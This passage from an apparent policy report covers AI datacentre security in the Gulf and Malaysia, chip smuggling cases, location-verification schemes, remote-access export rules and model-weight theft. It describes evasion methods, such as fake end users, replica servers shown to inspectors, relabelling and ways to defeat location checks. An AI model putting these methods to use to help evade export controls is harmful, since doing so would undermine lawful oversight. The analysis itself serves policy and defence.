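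Stronger walls and roofs should work best against fragments and small drones. A heavy cruise missile is much harder to stop. Burying the chips helps more, but a 100-megawatt site still has to get rid of nearly 100 megawatts of heat, so much of the cooling equipment stays on the surface, along with the power lines. An attacker could still shut the site down by hitting that equipment, but the chips would survive, and the owner could replace pumps and transformers for far less than the chips cost. A site buried in the UAE's mountains would also have less warning of an attack, because the mountains are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

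Hardening a datacentre is affordable if it does not slow construction. A 100-megawatt site costs about $1.1 billion, excluding IT equipment. If hardening raised that by half, it would add $570 million, or 15 percent of the total capital cost, which is about as much as a one-year delay would cost. Digging tunnels could easily add that much to the cost and also delay the site by a year.

Air defence is mainly the state's job. The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, according to three of Reuters' sources. An interceptor can cost many times more than the drone it destroys, but that is still cheap if it saves a $3.8 billion building. Supply is a harder problem than cost, because the same interceptors have to protect cities, air bases and oil plants, and an attacker can send more drones than the defenders can shoot down. Stargate UAE may be better protected because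 it is close to Al Dhafra, but Al Dhafra is also one of Iran's main targets.

The biggest proposed change is to spread the later phases across the country. If each site has a 10 percent chance of being out of action for a year, a single 5-gigawatt campus has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. If the risks are independent, five 1-gigawatt sites have a 41 percent chance of losing at least one but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all five. The average loss is half a gigawatt in both cases. However, Amazon's experience suggests that the risks to sites in one small country are far from independent.

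Spreading datacentres across separate sites would reduce the average loss only if the attacker ran short of weapons or if a campus could fail all at once. The second is the better argument for dispersal. One missile would not destroy a campus of fifty buildings, but it might hit a substation that supplies all of them. Separate sites with their own power and cables avoid that problem, but each needs its own grid connection, guards and air defence. A very large training run also becomes harder because its chips have to exchange data over long distances. Inference is much easier to divide, so a dispersed network would be a better fit for a host that mainly wants to serve users than for one that wants to train the largest models.

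## How controlled chips are diverted to restricted buyers

Spreading datacentres across a country would also give American inspectors more sites to monitor. The US government fears that chips it allows into the UAE or Malaysia will end up with restricted entities, mostly in China. Court records show fairly well how such diversion happens, though nearly all of them are American.

The simplest route is resale, as when a start-up buys servers for its own use, runs out of money and sells them to whoever pays most. In other cases the first buyer never meant to use the chips, and the paperwork falsely names a company in a permitted country as the end user. That company may be a shell, with a bank account and an address but no datacentre. In the third route, the only one that involves a working datacentre, chips are stolen from the site where they were already running or removed with the owner's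 agreement.

### Cases in the American courts

The largest case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that an unnamed Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be the end user. They say at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The defendants allegedly showed the manufacturer's auditors thousands of non-working replicas and tried to deceive a Commerce Department inspector the same way.

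One of the three accused, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Wally Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The third, a manager in Taiwan, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro itself is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove the case against the other two.

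In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, partly with money from China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation, and The Wire China reports that both pleaded not guilty.

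Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes these two cases and two more:

| Case | What prosecutors describe | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million sent to China | One guilty plea, one denial, one defendant a fugitive in March 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million exported or attempted | Owner and company pleaded guilty, two others pleaded not guilty |
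| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips exported, 50 H200 chips stopped | Charges announced in November 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million of servers | Charges announced in October 2026 |

Conspiring to break the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, but actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). This is only one case, but a year in prison may not deter people who expect to make millions.

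### The reports of November 2026

Journalists have also found chips reaching buyers in China. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported in November on Nvidia purchases by universities that the United States had blacklisted, and on Megaspeed, a fast-growing technology company in Singapore. Procurement records can show what a university bought, or at least tried to buy, but they are much weaker evidence of how the chips entered the country. The United States still allows some H200 chips into China case by case.

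Megaspeed became a political problem for Nvidia because of chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The alleged intelligence links are separate from the question of whether any chips were diverted, and no court has made a finding on either.

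CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that two American customers of Nvidia have Chinese owners. This ownership could give China access to the chips, but it doesn't prove that any chip left California.

### How many chips

No one knows how many controlled chips are diverted. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, more than the first two buildings of Stargate UAE will hold, though the smuggled chips were of an older generation. They extrapolated from public evidence about smuggling deals and sellers. The range is wide because no one knows what share of the deals becomes public.

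A Financial Times report suggests a similar scale. It found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year at the same rate.

The court cases account for less. Dennis adds up the four in the table and gets $974 million, or about 24,000 chips at the same price. But this total combines servers that allegedly reached China with attempted exports and, in the Florida case, payments received. It also counts only $510 million of the Supermicro servers. If all $2.5 billion worth went to China, the total would be about $3 billion, or 74,000 chips. Even that is about half the median estimate for 2024 alone, and the cases span several years. There isn't enough evidence to tell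 whether prosecutors have found a minority of the trade or the median is too high.

### Whether a large campus is a likely source

These cases all began with orders to manufacturers or distributors, not in large working datacentres, and the chips were diverted before anyone installed them at the stated destination. One of the accused in Florida ran an American distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). In another prosecution, the US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants named companies in Thailand as the supposed buyers of servers from California. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes the same combination of legitimate-looking companies and stops in Southeast Asia.

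This is partly because of where investigators look. American prosecutors find it easier to get evidence about a warehouse in Houston than about one in Abu Dhabi, and the Gulf campuses had very few chips until 2026. But there are also physical reasons to expect less diversion from a campus. One of Nvidia's GB300 systems weighs more than a tonne and is connected to liquid-cooling pipes. Taking ten systems would remove 720 chips and cut the site's power use by 1.4 megawatts. The operator's software would show that the machines were missing within minutes. A tenant such as OpenAI, which pays for those chips, would also want to know where they had gone.

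Matching the median estimate for 2024 would take more than 1,900 of these systems, nearly all of the equipment in three 100-megawatt buildings. No one could hide diversion on that scale from an American operator working on the site. A state that had sent the operator home could divert the systems openly, but it would have to give up new chips.

It is easier to imagine chips being diverted in smaller numbers, as they fail or are replaced. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, a site with 100,000 chips sends away or scraps 5,000 a year, some of which may be repairable. When the owner replaces a whole generation of chips, the old ones may be worth little to the site but a lot to a buyer in China who can't get anything better. A licence that covers the first delivery carefully but has few rules for spare parts and retired chips would do little to prevent diversion when it is easiest.

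A buyer's size is also a poor guide to whether it will divert chips. If the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case bought $2.5 billion of servers, it was a large buyer. At $40,000 per chip, that is more than 60,000 chips, which would need roughly 100 megawatts of power. Prosecutors say the servers were supposed to be in storage. Chips in a warehouse are much easier to move than chips in use, whoever owns them. On this evidence, Malaysia's many separate owners and trading companies are a greater diversion risk than Stargate UAE, at least while American companies run the Abu Dhabi site.

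### Checks on buyers and serial numbers

Before a sale, the exporter should find out who the buyer is, who owns it, and whether it can use the chips it has ordered. These checks catch names on government blacklists and newly formed companies with no staff. They can also catch orders that don't match the buyer's facilities. A buyer ordering 60,000 chips, for example, should be able to name the datacentre that will house them and show that it has enough power to run them.

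Such checks depend on people who lose a sale if they ask too many questions. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) says that US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's own checks. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that insiders helped deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff. An honest exporter can also be fooled, because the company it checks may be real but misstate its purpose.

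Manufacturers record the serial number of each chip they sell and who bought it, so investigators who find a chip in China can trace it to its first buyer. These records can also expose a customer who requests repairs for a chip that should be in another country. But investigators first need to find the chip, and a restricted buyer will avoid sending it to Nvidia for repair. Labels on the outside are weak evidence because they can be moved. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Supermicro case moved labels from real servers to the replicas. An identity stored in the chip's electronics is much harder to fake, but somebody has to switch the chip on to read it.

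### Inspections and approved operators

An inspector can visit a site to check whether the machines are there. In the Supermicro case, the site reportedly held replicas, which is a good reason to test machines instead of counting them.

Inspectors don't need to test every one. EconoTimes reports that an inspection in one of its five cases involved 2,107 servers. Suppose a tenth of them were fake. An inspector who picked 30 at random and had each one run a short program would find at least one fake with a probability of

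1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96 percent.

If only 1 percent of the servers were fake, testing 30 would find a fake just 26 percent of the time, and the inspector would need to test about 280 to be reasonably sure of finding one. Random tests are therefore good at catching large-scale diversion but often miss small thefts. They also work only if the inspector chooses the servers and the owner has little time to prepare. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the "periodic" audits mentioned in the bill might give owners enough warning to rearrange things, whereas short notice is normal in nuclear inspections.

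Surprise visits are hard to arrange when the host government has to cooperate, and there are far more buyers than inspectors. It would make sense for inspectors to visit warehouses and new companies first, and to rely on regular reports from the large campuses.

Approval schemes, such as the 2024 BIS programme for datacentres, are meant to help with this shortage of inspectors. Supervising an approved company can reveal a change of owner or a missing report. An operator that will need new chips in four years also has a strong reason to follow the rules and keep its approval, although a shell company with no long-term business lacks this incentive.

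The weakness of approval is that an approved company can receive large deliveries with less scrutiny of each one, as G42 now can under the July 2026 rule. Approval also doesn't address buyers outside the scheme. It has to consider who owns a company as well as where it is based, because the two California companies that CBS News found would look American to anyone who checked only their addresses.

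### How a chip could prove where it is

A location check might alert the US government within a day that a chip had moved, which none of these controls would do. The chip would contain a secret key that its owner could not read. A server at a known place would send the chip a random number over the internet, the chip would sign the number with its key, and the server would measure how long the answer took. Because the number is random, nobody could prepare the answer in advance.

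Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go there and back, so if the answer takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres can be at most

d ≤ 200 × t / 2.

If a server in Abu Dhabi queries a chip and gets the answer 4 milliseconds later, the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. Even if the signal made the round trip at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 600 kilometres. China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so the chip can't be in China.

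Timing a chip's reply to a server gives only the maximum distance between them. Indirect cable routes and busy networks can delay the reply, so a chip in Abu Dhabi might sometimes take 30 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can also delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer. After a slow reply, it makes sense to test again, perhaps from several servers, and to send an inspector if the chip never answers quickly.

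The check should work well in the Gulf and in Johor, which is about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China. Northern Thailand is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so for the check to work there, the server would have to be very close to the chip and the connection very direct.

A chip that never connects to the internet cannot answer a location check. This is suspicious for a commercial datacentre but normal for a military one. A well-equipped state might also extract the key from a chip and use it to answer from somewhere else. Doing this for thousands of chips would be much harder than relabelling boxes, but the security of the key is the main technical question about location checks. Location checks also cannot detect a restricted company remotely using a chip that is where it should be.

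In December 2025 Nvidia announced a service that lets datacentre owners monitor their own chips, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from signal delays. Nvidia described installation as optional, so an honest owner could use the software to reassure the US government, but a smuggler would not install it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. According to Rehman, that version would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to impose the requirement.

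The mechanism could be a signal from the chip, an inspection of the site or a statement from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), so it need not be a location check. These options offer very different levels of protection, so much depends on which one the Commerce Department chooses. For example, a company that lied about being the end user would presumably be willing to sign another false statement.

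The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December the Senate banking chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that it included all three. The House was due to vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one has a good chance of becoming law, but the Senate and the president must also approve it.

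Even then, the requirement could come too late for chips already delivered. If the final law includes the one-year limit and the Commerce Department takes the full year, exporters could ship chips without the mechanism until about the end of 2027. The first 100,000 chips for Stargate UAE should arrive well before that. A software update might add a location check to some of them if the owner agreed.

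### Cost, privacy and sovereignty

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia seems less worried in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him that they could do the tracking, though never in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account when MIT Technology Review asked. Still, signal timing is old technology, and Nvidia's own software uses it.

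Opponents also fear that American companies would lose exports. Three companies that develop location technology told Congress in a letter that better verification would speed up licences and so increase sales, according to Sputnik's account of an NBC report (2026). The companies admitted that they would profit from the bill, but the figures support their argument. If location checks raised the price of IT equipment by 1 percent, equipping a 100-megawatt site would cost about $27 million more. A three-month delay costs $178 million on the Carnegie study's figures, so the checks would pay for themselves if they brought the opening forward by two weeks. That benefit would disappear if Washington required the checks but didn't issue licences any faster.

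**Privacy and security.** Nvidia has warned that compulsory "kill switches" or backdoors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*. Supporters can answer that a location check is neither, because the server measures how long the chip takes to sign and return a number, and doesn't need to see customer data or be able to turn the chip off. But the checks would still reveal roughly how many chips an owner has and where they are, which is valuable information in a region where Iran publishes maps of its targets. And once chips have to respond to an outside server, a later government could ask for more than their location.

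A host government may object on sovereignty grounds to thousands of machines on its territory reporting to a foreign company. The objection is strongest for the Emirati armed forces, which have good reasons to keep their AI chips off the internet. It is weaker for commercial sites, because the host has already accepted American export law, and an automatic check that reveals only whether a chip is within a few hundred kilometres is less intrusive than a foreign official inspecting the building. The host could also run the timing servers jointly with the United States, so that neither had to trust the other's measurements.

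*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China also objects to the three chip bills, calling them a threat to global supply chains. Host governments that dislike being monitored may have some sympathy with Beijing. Chinese chips would come without American tracking, but China probably doesn't have enough to export, since restricted buyers there still pay smugglers for Nvidia chips.

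## How restricted companies use chips they cannot buy

A location check can show that a chip is still in Johor, but not who is using it. A Chinese company can rent the chip from a datacentre there, send it programs and data over the internet, and download the results. If the company is training a model, the results include the model weights, which it can run on hardware in China.

China may get more computing by renting remote access to chips than by smuggling them. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimates that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from datacentres in the United States and the rest from other countries (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). Most of the American share is ByteDance's, which the group expects to reach the equivalent of 60,000 Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. That implies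 a worldwide total of at least 460,000, nearly as many chips as the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would hold. This total is rough because the ByteDance estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000. By comparison, the median estimate for smuggling in 2024 was 140,000 older chips.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

American export rules cover shipments and transfers of chips. Renting seems to involve neither, because the operator keeps the chip and the customer receives only the output of its own program.

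BIS concluded in January 2009 that the export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Similarly, foreign customers could run controlled software on American servers as long as they could not download it.

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent thousands of them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials were examining how Chinese companies did this in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

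### What US law covers at the end of 2026

**Foreign subsidiaries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 but did not require datacentres to stop using chips they had received while the position was unclear, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Another rule would have extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they own at least half, but BIS suspended it until 9 November 2026 and may extend the suspension (BIS, 2025).

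In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers may need a licence if they know that a foreign cloud company will use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. American companies and citizens are also barred from supporting such training. These rules depend on the purpose of the training, which is hard to prove. Armed forces can also later use a model that a company trained as a chatbot.

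A licence can limit remote use of the chips it covers, but its conditions bind only those who need a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply to sell chips such as the H200 to China. Baker McKenzie lists customer checks and remote-access safeguards among the conditions.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, November 2026) controls the chips that make large-scale renting possible, though BIS still does not treat renting itself as an export. Datacentres need a licence to take on large Chinese customers, because the rule treats a change of use as a transfer within the country. Exporters also need a licence if they know that a datacentre will use the chips for such customers. BIS decides each case individually.

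The rule covers computing provided "to or for" these customers, so an operator can't avoid it by training a model itself and then sending it to China, a possibility that the researcher Konstantin Pilz raised in Transformer in 2024. American operators abroad also have to comply. Their exemption in Malaysia and four other countries covers only the separate licence for importing chips.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), Morrison Foerster explains. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For Nvidia's GB200 this is about 10,000 × 4, or 40,000. The number of chips a datacentre can provide without a licence is therefore

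12,000,000 / 40,000 = 300.

For the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, it is roughly 760. That TPP is also below the ceiling of 21,000 that Pillsbury gives for chips BIS will consider licensing for sale to China.

Three hundred GB200 chips, 0.6 percent of the 50,000 at the 100-megawatt example site, could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V3 in December 2024 and reported that the run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast. The rule makes it harder to train the largest models, but a company could still train one that would have been among the best in the world two years ago.

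The rule has two large gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, and it does not cover datacentres in the United States, so ByteDance can continue renting there.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* could close the second gap by letting the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of American technology over a network, if the commerce secretary finds that this use could seriously threaten national security. The bill's wording is not limited to chips abroad. Its Senate sponsors argue that the 2018 export law does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

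The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* shows that the bill reached the Senate the next day and had gone no further by June. It is not one of the three chip bills in the annual defence bill, and it will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

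### From California to Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres, a server maker in California, had sold 32 of Nvidia's GB200 systems to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat had installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

| Step | In 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres, which is one-third owned by Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese company | Lawful, because Aivres is American and not on the blacklist itself | Lawful |
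| Aivres sells the systems to Indosat | Lawful without a licence | Needs a licence |
| Indosat rents the chips to INF Tech | Lawful, because renting was not an export | Needs a licence |
| INF Tech trains models for finance and healthcare | Lawful | Lawful, if the rental has a licence |
| INF Tech trains models for military intelligence | Would make the supply unlawful if the supplier knew | No change |

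Each system has 72 chips, so INF Tech had access to 2,304 chips. Their combined TPP is about 92 million, nearly eight times the new limit. Indosat has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.

Nobody in this chain needed to lie, unlike in the smuggling cases. But lawful renting can give smugglers a cover story, because a company with Chinese tenants has a plausible reason to buy a very large number of chips. Rogelberg reports that US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing on at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. An inspector would have to establish both where Megaspeed's chips are and who has been using them.

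### What the UAE's new status changed

Just Security argued that the UAE's move to country group A:5 in July 2026 also removed the limits on Chinese remote use of its datacentres, because those limits were conditions of licences that approved buyers such as G42 no longer needed.

The critics were largely right at the time. Once goods no longer need a licence, the export regulations generally lift the conditions on earlier shipments of the same goods, so G42's first chips were probably free of those conditions too. The July rule requires all end users of the chips to be on the approved list. But BIS has long held that a customer that only rents computing time does not receive the chip, so it may not count as an end user. The rules on military use still applied.

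The gap lasted about four months. The November rule applies everywhere, including the UAE, and A:5 status gives no exemption from it. It also covers chips G42 received during the gap, if G42 starts using them for large Chinese customers. But a licence could have required regular reports, and could also have set a limit far below 300 chips or barred a particular customer.

According to Transformer, G42 promised in 2024 not to do business with any company on the US export-control list. That promise is much narrower than the November rule, because ByteDance and many other Chinese AI developers were not on the list. The agreement to reserve the Abu Dhabi campus for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers restricts who sells the computing more than who ends up using it.

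For now, G42's need to renew its approval by April 2027 probably matters more than these promises or its reported plan to become an American company. The UAE also has something to lose, because BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export status.

### What an operator can find out about its customers

The November rule requires datacentre operators and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers. BIS can examine their records afterwards, but the operator does most of the checking.

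| Check | What the operator can see | What can mislead it | Who can audit the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, bank and login locations | A reseller, a front company or a disguised internet connection | The chip supplier before a sale, BIS afterwards |
| Ownership | Company registers and shareholder documents | Shareholders who act for someone else | BIS, with help from foreign registries |
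| Amount used | Chips and hours rented by each account | Several accounts or several datacentres | BIS, from bills and technical logs |
| Type of work | Power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are | Encryption, or a false description of the work | BIS or a technical auditor, if the customer cooperates |

Resellers are the main difficulty in identifying who uses a datacentre's chips. If the operator rents 5,000 chips to a cloud company in Singapore, it deals only with that company, which may have hundreds of customers of its own. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator should ask who those customers are, but it may have no way to verify the answer. Login locations help a little, although a customer can route its connection through another country.

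A company can look European and still have a Chinese parent. SemiAnalysis gave the example of the Swedish carmaker Volvo, which would have counted as Chinese under the AI Diffusion Rule because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it. Volvo's ownership is public, but other companies' owners can be harder to trace. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) of the research organisation C4ADS had to combine trade and company records from several countries to trace the ownership of one importer of $4.6 billion of chips. An ordinary sales department is unlikely to do that for every customer.

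The operator knows exactly how many chips each account rents because it sends the bill. A restricted company could still use ten front companies to rent 250 chips each. The rule adds up computing across linked datacentres, meaning sites that share work as one system, but an operator can't see what its customer rents from a competitor. Chips at ten separate sites are poorly suited to training one large model, though they would be fine for inference or many small experiments.

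A datacentre operator can often tell training from inference without reading any data. Training usually keeps a large group of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while the load from inference rises and falls with demand. But the operator can't tell what the model is for. With confidential computing, the chip encrypts data while processing it, so even the operator can't read it. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, and SemiAnalysis warned that the monitoring requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule would have made confidential computing effectively illegal.

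The November rule mostly avoids that conflict because it is based on the number of chips and the location of headquarters. The exemption for recommender systems brings the conflict back, because the chips that select videos for ByteDance can also train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to find out which of the two the chips are being used for.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill could help honest companies that worry about breaking confidentiality, but it gives a company no reason to report a customer it wants to keep.

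### The incentive to accept the wrong customer

An operator gains the most from accepting a customer it should refuse when it has empty capacity. If the 100-megawatt example site sells half its chip-hours at $4 each, it loses $190 million a year. Suppose a Chinese company then offers to rent another 20 percent of the chip-hours at the same price through a reseller. After variable costs, this would bring in $324 million a year and turn the loss into a profit of $134 million. Even at $2 an hour, it would cut the loss to about $40 million. If the site were already full, the same customer at $4 would add nothing, because it would replace another customer paying the same price.

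The threat of losing access to new chips helps owners resist this temptation, but it has the least effect on those who are most tempted. An owner close to default may care more about next month's rental income than about new chips it could not afford anyway. Operators that screen customers strictly also lose business to laxer competitors, as G42 has complained.

Idle capacity and leakage are linked for a host country because a ban on Chinese tenants lowers utilisation unless other customers replace them, and low utilisation makes the ban harder to enforce. Malaysia is more exposed to this than the UAE because Chinese companies already rent space in Johor. One remedy would be for a body that does not depend on the rent, such as a host regulator working with BIS, to approve the largest customers.

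Some evidence suggests that tighter rules left capacity unsold in 2026, but it comes from the United States. The Chinese news service 财联社 gave the new export rule as one reason for the fall in chip rents, which accompanied the surplus that The Information described in late November. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because B300 prices began to fall a month before BIS announced it. Some sellers may have expected the rule, though, since the government had been studying overseas rentals since the summer.

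No comparable evidence of idle chips has come from Malaysia or the Gulf, but it is early to expect any, because datacentres with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence. Rogelberg reports that SemiAnalysis still expects Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas datacentres between 2026 and 2029.

### Whether renting is better than selling

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole. The best argument for that view is that the supplier country can end a rental but can't recall a chip it has sold. While a rental lasts, Chinese developers pay for American technology instead of Huawei's, and the operator has records of how much computing they use.

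The main objection is that a company keeps the weights of any model it finished training before its account was closed. The 90 days that BIS gave existing customers are long enough for a substantial training run. Cutting off access also depends on noticing the customer and on the operator obeying. Huang himself weakened the case by telling the senators that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. If that is true, a policy that bans sales but allows rentals achieves little, while Nvidia still earns money from the chips.

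Renting is easier to defend when the chips are in the United States, where the government can order the operator to stop and can more easily gather intelligence. Rogelberg cites a Carnegie article that suggests this is why Chinese companies prefer third countries. The November rule doesn't cover American datacentres, so it may push some of those customers to use them. That may be reasonable for inference, because the service stops when access does. It is harder to justify for training, since a Chinese company can take home a model it has trained wherever the datacentre is.

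John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule's effect now depends largely on which licences BIS grants. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says the US could use technology controls as a bargaining tool with China or enforce them strictly, but considers a middle path more likely. In that case, a datacentre in Johor could gain or lose its Chinese tenants with each round of talks between Washington and Beijing.

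## How AI models can be stolen from a foreign site

A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor still has to train its own model, while a thief who copies the weights of a finished model needs only enough chips to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At $40,000 per chip, $200 million would buy 5,000 smuggled chips.

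Weights are also much easier to move than chips. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A single server with eight H200 chips has just enough memory to hold it.

The owner can't undo the theft of a model's weights, because the thief can copy them any number of times and run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. A diverted chip, by comparison, wears out and does one job at a time. RAND counts one leak, or arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases, people outside the company who had legitimate access passed the weights on, and no one broke into a foreign datacentre.

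One advantage of diverted chips over a stolen model is that they can train new models for years, while the stolen model loses value as better ones appear. Stealing a model therefore does the most damage when it is far ahead of anything the thief could build or download.

### Which threats depend on location

A remote hacker can attack a server in Texas as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. Some of a model's abilities can also leak through its ordinary answers. In distillation, a company asks a competitor's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation takes computing power and produces an imitation instead of a copy, but keeping every datacentre in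 America would not prevent it.

Other threats depend on location. At a foreign site, local technicians, guards and the companies that maintain the cooling and networks can all get close to the machines, and the host government can order them to help it. RAND warns that companies will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. This warning is relevant to the UAE because DarkMatter, the state-controlled company that G42 partly absorbed, hacked journalists.

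Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2024 that American intelligence would also be less able to prevent or investigate thefts abroad. Just Security argues that the July 2026 export rule made this worse by reducing what the US government can see and legally demand in the UAE.

A host that seized a datacentre would lose its supply of new chips, but it might copy a model without anyone finding out. The UAE would still risk its whole technology relationship with the United States. Chinese intelligence has much less to lose, so a Chinese agent among the staff is probably a greater danger than an order from the Emirati government.

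### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels (SL), each defined by the kinds of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. The higher levels also require several independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the model's weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | – |
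| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

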